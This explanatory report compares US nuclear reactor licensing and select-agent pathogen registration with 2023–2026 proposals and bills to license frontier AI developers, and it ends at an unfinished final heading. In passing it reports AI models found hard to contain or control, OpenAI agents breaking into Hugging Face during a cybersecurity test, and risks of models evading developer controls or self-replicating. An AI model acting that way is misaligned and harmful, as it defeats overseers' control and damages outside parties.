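# Licensing nuclear reactors and dangerous-pathogen laboratories as a model for frontier AI

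## How reactor licences and select-agent registrations work

A licence is permission that a government body grants before an activity starts and can later suspend or withdraw. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, before it may build or run a power reactor. A laboratory that wants to keep live anthrax bacteria needs a similar permission, called a registration, from the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as severe threats to people, animals or plants.

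Since 2023 legislators and researchers have proposed similar controls for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Whether the state's way of controlling a few dangerous sites can work for a few AI developers depends largely on who must ask permission under the two older regimes, for what, and what the regulator has to find before it agrees.

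### Four tools, and how they differ from liability

Both regimes rely on four tools. The first is advance permission, which requires applicants to satisfy the regulator before they operate a reactor or possess select agents. Inspections continue afterwards because pipes corrode and staff become less careful. A register records who holds what, and where. Sanctions range from a supervised plan of corrections to fines and loss of the permission, and violators can also face criminal prosecution.

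The register matters far more for pathogen laboratories than for reactors. Nobody can hide a power reactor, so the NRC hardly needs a list to find one. A vial of bacteria fits in a pocket, and an inspector can visit a laboratory only if the government knows it exists. AI developers fall somewhere between the two, because a large data centre is conspicuous but a finished model is a set of files that fits on a few disks.

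Unlike licensing, accident law lets a company act without prior permission, but a court can make it pay if someone is harmed. The threat of having to pay should keep the company careful. This suits harms that victims can prove and defendants can afford. A meltdown could cost more than the operator owns, and the victims of an outbreak might never trace it to a particular laboratory. Congress weakened liability further for reactors in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped what operators must pay after an accident, so the law relies mainly on licensing to keep reactors safe. The argument for licensing AI developers uses the same reasoning, so its strength depends on how likely AI is to cause harm on that scale. Liability may be enough when a chatbot gives one user bad medical advice.

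### A reactor, from application to first fuel

According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023), every American power reactor except Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, received a permit to build and then a separate licence to operate. In the process described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the applicant writes an assessment of the plant's environmental effects and a safety analysis report, which contains the design, data on the site, and a set of hypothetical accidents with the features that should prevent or soften each one. NRC staff check that the file is complete enough to review, then examine the surrounding population, earthquakes and floods, the plant's response to the hypothetical accidents, the applicant's technical competence, routine discharges and emergency plans. They publish their findings in a safety evaluation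 report.

NRC staff mostly evaluate evidence that the applicant provides. When the NRC certifies a standard design, for example, it relies primarily on information from the applicant. An AI regulator would probably start out relying on applicants in the same way, but with less independent engineering knowledge for checking what they submit.

Alongside the staff review, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, examines the application and reports to the five commissioners who head the agency. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, the staff also draft an environmental impact statement, take comments from the public and other agencies, and publish a final version that responds to them. The Atomic Energy Act requires a public hearing before the agency issues any construction permit. Traditionally, a three-member board conducts the hearing, with a lawyer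 as chair and two technical members. Outsiders may submit statements or petition to join as full parties.

The construction permit is based on a close review of the site but, as the National Academies point out, only a general description of the reactor. The owner submits the final design later, in a second safety analysis report, usually during construction. The staff and the advisory committee then review the plant again. This time a hearing takes place only if someone whose interests the licence might affect asks for one. The owner may load fuel once it has an operating licence.

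### "Adequate protection"

Before it grants a licence, the NRC must have enough information to find that the use of nuclear material "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". This requirement comes from section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which appears in the U.S. Code as *License applications*.

The leading interpretation comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The case concerned a 1985 NRC rule on "backfits", the safety changes the agency can order at reactors that already have a licence. The rule let the NRC weigh costs against benefits, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never allows the agency to consider cost. The court held that the NRC must ignore cost when it decides what adequate protection requires and when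 it enforces that level. But adequate protection is not absolute protection, and the NRC may order improvements beyond it. It may consider cost when ordering those improvements, even through a strict cost-benefit analysis. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the rule allowed cost to influence decisions about adequate protection.

The court did not say where the line between the tiers falls. The American Nuclear Society notes that neither the Act, the NRC nor the courts have ever defined adequate protection concretely. In practice, a plant that complies with the NRC's technical rules is presumed to meet the standard.

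That presumption gives the phrase most of its meaning, which complicates borrowing it for AI. Congress could easily copy the phrase into an AI statute, but the rules behind it took decades to develop, and engineers wrote them around one type of reactor, the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core. The National Academies found that those rules may be inappropriate or inapplicable for other reactor types. If nuclear rules transfer badly from one type of reactor to another, an AI regulator would have to write nearly all of its own. Until it did, its officials would decide what "adequate" meant, and their interpretation could change from year to year.

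### Fermi 1 and the end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The NRC inherited its procedure from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1954 was responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. The historians Mazuzan and Walker describe the AEC as persistently trying to protect the public without imposing rules so restrictive that they would stunt the industry. The two aims conflicted in one early case.

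In 1956 a company applied to build Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, recount that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told Congress he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, though the agency had not finished its review. The advisory committee found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the AEC issued the construction permit anyway. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The justices held that Congress had contemplated a step-by-step procedure, in which the agency had to make its positive safety finding before licensing operation. Some years later a fault in the sodium circulation melted 2 of the plant's 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation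 escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues stress that the incident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection.

The Court's reading has a sound physical basis. A reactor without fuel is inert, so the second permission still comes before the danger, although by then the owner has spent a fortune on the building and will push hard for approval. If an AI licence had the same two steps, one for training and one for public release, the second permission could come after the danger begins. A trained model already has whatever abilities training gave it, and its developer can use it inside the company long before release. The decisive finding would therefore have to come earlier than it does for a reactor, when there is less to inspect.

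By the late 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities wanted faster decisions, while critics wanted stricter ones and doubted that an agency that also promoted nuclear power would deliver them. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety to the new NRC, which opened in 1975. The same conflict between promotion and safety could arise for AI, since the federal centre that evaluates advanced models is in the Commerce Department, whose mission includes promoting American industry.

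### The combined licence and the rewriting of 2026

Under the two-step route, an owner could finish a plant and then learn that the operating licence required expensive changes. In 1989 the NRC added an alternative, the combined licence, which approves construction and conditional operation together. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses that the owner must carry out, each with a criterion for passing. The owner cannot load fuel until the NRC has verified that the finished plant meets the criteria. At least 180 days before fuel loading, the NRC publishes a notice, and objectors may then seek a hearing only on the ground that the plant does not or will not meet a criterion.

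This arrangement works only if engineers can specify, years ahead, the tests that a safe plant will pass. They largely can for reactors, but there is no agreed list of tests that would show an AI model is safe, so regulators would have little to write into the conditions of a combined licence for AI.

The 1989 rules also let applicants get some approvals separately. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the early site permit, which lets a company "bank" an approved location for 10 to 20 years before choosing a reactor, and the design certification, which approves a standard reactor design for 15 years regardless of where it is built. A manufacturing licence covers a plant built in a factory for use elsewhere. However, the National Academies warn that early approval tends to freeze a design before builders have discovered its problems, and later changes may need fresh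 approval.

The NRC is now revising much of this, under the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, an additional licensing route open to any reactor technology. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) keeps the mandatory hearing, because the statute requires it, but removes the presiding officer's environmental findings. In July the NRC (2026) proposed changes to nearly every stage of a plant's life. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) highlights a general licence to start building parts with no safety significance as soon as the agency dockets an application, and licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20. Patel (2026), in *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*, reported a major proposed rewrite of the environmental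 rules that same month. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the agency plans to focus the advisory committee on novel and safety-significant questions. Anyone who proposes "an NRC for AI" should therefore specify which version of the NRC's procedure they mean, since the 2027 procedure will differ considerably from the one used in 2020.

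The NRC continues to oversee a plant after licensing it. It stations its own employees, known as resident inspectors, at the plants full time. An owner cannot sell the licence, or control of the company that holds it, without the NRC's written consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses* section, the NRC can revoke a licence because of a material false statement in the application or conditions that an inspection reveals.

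### A laboratory, from application to first vial

Congress began regulating pathogens later, and at first it regulated only their transfer. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 directed the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and control their transfer, so laboratories that shipped or received them had to register. A laboratory that already held a strain and never sent it anywhere did not. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended control to possession and use. The Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act, part of the same law, did the same for agents that threaten animals and plants.

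A university, company or agency that wants to hold a listed agent now starts by naming a "responsible official", who has the authority to make the institution comply and answers to the government for it. The institution files APHIS/CDC Form 1, an application that lists the agents it wants, the rooms where it will keep and use them, the work it plans and every person who will have access. It must also have written plans for security, biosafety and emergencies.

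Each of those people needs individual approval. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs an electronic records check for "restricted persons", who include people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users and people in the country illegally. Because the check relies on records, it cannot detect what an applicant intends to do. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and 18 people whom the FBI identified as restricted. The most common ground was the immigration rule, which applied to seven of the 18. The low refusal rate might mean that the check deters unsuitable applicants or that it catches few of them, and the figures do not show which.

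Inspectors visit the premises before FSAP approves a new registration. The certificate covers particular agents, places and activities and lasts at most three years, and the institution must have it amended to add an agent or a room. Inspections continue through those three years. FSAP must also approve every transfer in advance, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. In 2024 FSAP approved 231 transfers, 53 of them imports, and institutions completed 188. Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories are exempt because they cannot know in advance what a patient's sample contains. If one identifies a listed agent, it must report the find and then promptly destroy the sample or pass it to a registered laboratory.

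The Federal Select Agent Program's sanctions range from a voluntary corrective plan to suspension and revocation of the registration. The programme can also refer a case to other federal offices for civil fines, or notify the FBI of a possible crime. Registered institutions must immediately report any theft, loss or release, which includes a worker's exposure inside the building as well as an escape outside it. The programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which led to illness. Since it began in 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from work with select agents in regulated laboratories, though this record covers only registered laboratories.

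### Biosafety levels and Tier 1

Laboratories contain microbes according to four biosafety levels, which are separate from the select-agent list that determines who may hold them. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make a healthy adult ill, and staff can work with them on an open bench. At level 2, for moderate hazards such as salmonella, staff restrict access and use ventilated cabinets for any step that might throw droplets into the air. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The room has two sets of self-closing doors, and air flows inward to help keep microbes from escaping. At level 4, which is used for Ebola, workers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or reach into gas-tight cabinets through fixed gloves. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment laboratories.

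People often run the two systems together. A private laboratory can build level 3 rooms, grow tuberculosis in them and owe FSAP nothing, because the tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent. No general federal licence exists for the level itself. In the other direction, 28% of registered institutions have level 2 laboratories, 77% have level 3 and 3% have level 4, by the Federal Select Agent Program's count for 2024. (Many have more than one kind.)

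Tier 1 comprises the agents on the list that pose the greatest risk if misused, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. For these agents, FSAP requires more than the FBI check. The institution must assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep watching for warning signs afterwards, and put extra physical barriers and an intrusion alarm around the material. Of all registered institutions, 52% are registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. Proposals to impose heavier duties on only the most capable AI models follow a similar logic, but the pathogen regime shows that even the strictest tier can cover most of the institutions regulated.

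### How big the two regimes are

About 94 commercial power reactors operate in the United States, and Longstreth and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, was close to reopening. Regulating them takes a large agency. At its height around 2010, while it was preparing for a wave of new applications, the NRC had more than 4,000 staff and a budget of over $1 billion. That comes to roughly 40 employees per reactor, although this overstates the attention each plant gets because some staff worked on medical and industrial materials.

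At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved individuals. The CDC was the lead agency for 193 institutions and the Department of Agriculture for 37. Few institutions join or leave. During the year the program approved seven new registrations, out of three new applications and twelve left over from earlier years, and three institutions withdrew. It carried out 196 inspections, fewer than one per institution. For 2025 it reported issuing 164 final inspection reports, which took an average of 19 business days.

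Frontier AI would have by far the fewest licensees of the three regimes, perhaps a dozen companies. By contrast, only 17% of FSAP's institutions are commercial firms, while 36% are universities and 29% are state and local government bodies and other non-federal public laboratories. Most of these laboratories do not compete with each other for customers, and a delay of some months does them relatively little harm. AI developers release new models several times a year and race to release them before their competitors.

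### Site, organisation, material, product

A reactor licence covers several things that the law treats separately. Under the U.S. Code, an applicant must describe its technical and financial qualifications and its character; the amount, kind and source of its nuclear material; the place of use; and the specific characteristics of the facility. The licence combines these and, according to the NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors*, authorises "the licensee" to build and run a plant at a specified place. The NRC also issues separate licences for radioactive materials, which are widely used in industry, medicine and research, as Nuclear News' *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026) explains.

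| What the permission covers | Reactors | Pathogen laboratories | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Early site permit | The rooms named on the registration | A data centre |
| Organisation | The applicant's finances, skill and character | The institution, its responsible official and its approved staff | The developer |
| Material | Licences for radioactive material | The listed pathogen or toxin | Advanced chips, or a model's weights |
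| Product | Design certification | None | A particular model |

A licence for data centres would be the easiest to enforce, because a building that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide or move. It would cover the training of a model but not all of its later use, since anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere.

Inspectors can track some materials more easily than others. They can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. Pathogens are harder to track because they multiply, so a thief can take a drop and leave every vial in place. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system, are harder still because they can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. Chips are more like uranium in that they are physical objects, and since only a small number of companies make them, a government could plausibly keep a register of them.

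Licensing each model would resemble design certification, and would likewise fix the design once it was approved. Fifteen years is a reasonable life for an approved reactor design, while AI developers revise their models within months, so the regulator would repeatedly have to decide how large a change needs a new approval. This approach would also be poorly suited to models used inside the company, unless the duty to apply began before release.

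The organisation looks like the most natural place to attach an AI licence, and proposals since 2023 have often started there. The licence would remain in force when a developer replaced one model with the next, and it could cover security, staff and internal use as well as products. A rule like the NRC's on transfers would stop a buyer from acquiring the licence along with the company. But the law would still have to define which organisations need one. A utility needs a licence because it wants to run a reactor, and a university because it wants to hold anthrax, so in both cases the requirement depends on a physical thing. For AI the law would need some other trigger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, and a developer that stayed below the threshold, or trained abroad, would not need a licence.

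## Proposals to license frontier AI developers, 2023 to December 2026

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license companies like his own. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and audits by independent experts. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to build on existing regulators and write rules for particular uses of AI.

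A week later Altman and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries, but national regulators such as the NRC license them. The early nuclear comparisons therefore involved two different kinds of institution.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, turned the licensing idea into a short framework in September 2023. Companies would need a licence from an independent body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents, and the body could audit it.

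In 2024 four other senators proposed a narrower plan. According to the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, it addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and covered hardware, development and deployment. Developers would need a licence before releasing a model, and the licence's tier would determine how widely they could share it.

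Congress enacted neither plan. Altman changed his mind, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. Blumenthal and Hawley were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Licensing development, release or internal use

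Altman had spoken of licensing "efforts", which did not make clear when a company would need permission. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which addressed this by distinguishing a licence to develop a frontier model from a licence to deploy it. The paper treated licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards.

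A deployment licence that covers only public release is the easier kind to design, because the regulator has a finished model to test. But a developer never has to apply if it gives no outsider access, even if it uses the model internally to write software and run experiments. Most licensed industries lack this way out. A utility, for example, earns nothing from a reactor it may not run, whereas an AI developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells, above all by using it to build the next one.

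A licence required only for release would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use, and by late 2026 this was a practical problem. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown these models to be hard to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A strict release licence might give companies another reason to do so. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

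AI systems can also harm outsiders while a company is testing them internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. A licence that covers only release would have imposed no conditions on that evaluation.

A development licence would cover both cases, but the regulator would have to decide before the model existed, based on the company's security, staff and plans. A third option is to require testing before a developer first uses a finished model internally. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter, asked the Senate for something close to this (ARI, 2026). They wanted more examination of models before internal and external deployment, and binding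 standards written by the government. This option would not cover accidents during training and early testing, but it would give the evaluator a real model to examine.

### June 2026: licensing without a statute

While Congress debated, the executive branch began to control releases itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Under this framework, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

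Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw both. Export law lets the government require a licence before controlled technology goes to foreigners. A product that anyone can open in a browser will have foreign users, which is probably why the controls cut off the American public too. Both models became available again on 1 July.

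OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, saying the government had requested the limited release. Altman publicly called this bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own, but that together they do, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Lawfare also calls the result a de facto licensing system. The label fits fairly well, since GPT-5.6's release had to wait for permission and Anthropic lost a permission that no law had required it to obtain.

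The evidence for a standing system is thinner because it covers two companies over about five weeks, and OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary. The Center for American Progress replies that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Later events support that reading. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

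The framework lacks most parts of the NRC's procedure. A reactor applicant knows what to file, the NRC's staff publish a safety evaluation, and outsiders can ask for a hearing, whereas this framework is secret. The June actions also concerned who could use the models outside the company, so internal use of powerful models was largely unaffected.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills, one of them still a discussion draft, would replace these ad hoc arrangements with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. As now written, none would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval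 before a company releases a model.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which appears in the last column below.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private organisations, hired by the largest developers | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Private evaluators on a Commerce Department register |
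| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | A judge, at the department's request |
| What is licensed | The evaluators; large developers only file a statement | Each advanced model, before release | No licence, but models must meet government standards | Nothing; evaluators register |
| Timing | Filing and frameworks after one year; assessments a year after the first evaluator is licensed | Approval precedes release | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |

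The difference between an approval rule and a blocking power is clearest when the regulator is understaffed and falls behind. Under an approval rule such as the MONITOR Act's, a developer must wait for officials to approve a model, so a backlog delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Reactors faced similar delays around 1970, when utilities waited three years for a construction permit. Under a blocking power, a developer may proceed unless officials intervene, so a backlog lets unexamined models through.

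#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and its cosponsors include Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan.

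The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a register of large frontier developers rather than a licensing system. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing a complete one. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, while the bill counts a developer as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

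The bill does license the evaluators. To become an independent verification organisation, a private body must submit its tests and methods to a new under secretary of commerce and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The very largest developers must each hire one and open their records, systems and staff to it. The evaluator reports at least every six months and also covers risks from internal use. It can lose its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete, or if a model it has verified proves inadequately controlled and it gave no warning. It is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing its licence is the main external pressure on it.

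Under the FRONTIER Act's minimum standard, the evaluator must judge whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to cure diseases may therefore carry more risk of disaster than one that writes advertisements. The NRC, by contrast, must set the nuclear standard of adequate protection without regard to cost. One argument for the Act's trade-off is that delaying a useful model also leads to deaths. But the trade-off requires a safety auditor to forecast a model's value to society, and the developer, as the auditor's client, has a strong incentive to supply a high estimate.

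If the evaluator finds the precautions inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer must answer within 14 days, saying what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Under this part of the bill, a developer can be fined for violations such as refusing access or failing to report, but not for answering honestly and declining to make a recommended correction. In that case, the government could act only through its other powers, mainly the emergency order.

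An emergency order can halt development and internal use as well as deployment. Under the procedure described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the secretary of commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary may renew it only after making a new finding. The secretary must justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime.

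The emergency order would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause seems to rule out using such a risk to justify another export control like the one on 12 June, although an administration could still cite some other reason.

The July bill would have displaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's November revision dropped that provision, set a federal floor instead, and added recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks it covers, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Recursive self-improvement means AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself. The revision still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

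#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff argued that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. His MONITOR Act leaves evaluation to independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would also have the same limit as that approach, because it requires approval only for release, and a company would not need approval for a model it kept in-house.

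The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the bill's outline on 19 November, which proposed civil penalties and emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the fuller draft of early December, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

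The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating advanced AI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability or how much goes into building them, and require a set level of human oversight. Neither the NRC nor the select-agent programme has needed such a power. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would let the centre ban fully automated AI research. They rank the draft as the strongest of the three, although the MONITOR Act is the one that requires a licence. Their ranking seems right, because the SAFE AI Act covers models that a release licence would not.

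Its weakness is that most duties would not begin until around July 2028, even if the president signed it in January 2027. Assessments under the FRONTIER Act might also take a year and a half to start, because the under secretary has 180 days to write the rules for evaluators and the largest developers have until a year after the first evaluator gets its licence.

#### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

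In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been pitching to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

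Under Anthropic's draft bill, the secretary of commerce would also need a judge's approval to block a model's release. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives the company some credit for proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated parties tend to set standards they can meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, since in June the Commerce Department got Anthropic's models withdrawn without asking a judge first.

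Other proposals avoid licensing. Democrat Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care (a general legal obligation to avoid foreseeable harm), and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Under a ban, the regulator would not have to decide which applicants are safe, but someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

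*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper of November 2026, borrows more openly from the older regimes, adopting nuclear hazard categories, biosafety levels and examiners who work inside the regulated company. In their original fields, the hazard categories and biosafety levels rest on facts available in advance. The Department of Energy grades its own nuclear facilities largely by the radioactive material they hold, which determines how far an accident could reach. A laboratory usually picks its biosafety level based on what scientists already know about the microbe. There are no comparable facts about a new AI model, so its grade would have to come from tests on the model and would be only as reliable as those tests.

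### Free speech

AI licensing faces a First Amendment problem that licensing reactors or anthrax does not. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a law requiring people to get official permission before they speak or publish, is unconstitutional. Opponents can argue that software is speech, and that a licence to release a model is therefore a licence to publish.

The closest precedent involved export controls, the same tool that the Commerce Department used in June. In the 1990s, federal rules required a licence to post strong encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code can be expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision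 is not binding precedent. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, and the court saw no attempt to suppress an idea.

*Corley* offers the better defence of an AI licence. Programmers write source code for each other to read, but nobody writes a model's weights and hardly anyone can read them. A regulator who asks whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is asking about its function. The defence is much weaker if the regulator cares about the opinions in the model's answers. The Center for American Progress fears this, noting that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI" and could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

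The Supreme Court allows some permit requirements for speech if they include procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required a quick decision, prompt judicial review, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to meeting these requirements because they expire, the secretary has to justify them, and the developer can challenge them in court. The informal system of June 2026 offered none of these protections in advance. A standing approval rule such as the MONITOR Act's would need them more than an emergency power does, because it makes every applicant wait, including those whose models are harmless.

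National security can sometimes justify even a true prior restraint. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The case supports the argument for licensing dangerous models, but it also shows that an order achieves little once the information is available elsewhere. The same is likely true of model weights that someone has posted online.

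### Arbitrary power

Officials who can withhold permission can also show favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples: an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold up one developer while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. In an actual conflict, the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court over a contract dispute while the Commerce Department was restricting the company's models. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California held in August that one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

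The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants presidents to have a temporary power to restrict models. As safeguards, it proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The objection is therefore strongest against licensing without a statute, and a good statute would answer much of it. The July FRONTIER text requires the secretary to state in writing the factual basis for a final order, and Congress receives every order.

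However, the same text leaves the decision to one person. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement, and the president can dismiss the secretary at will. By contrast, five commissioners head the NRC. Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to a judge, which guards more firmly against abuse but delays action in cases where the risk is supposed to be imminent.

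### Whether a regulator could judge the application

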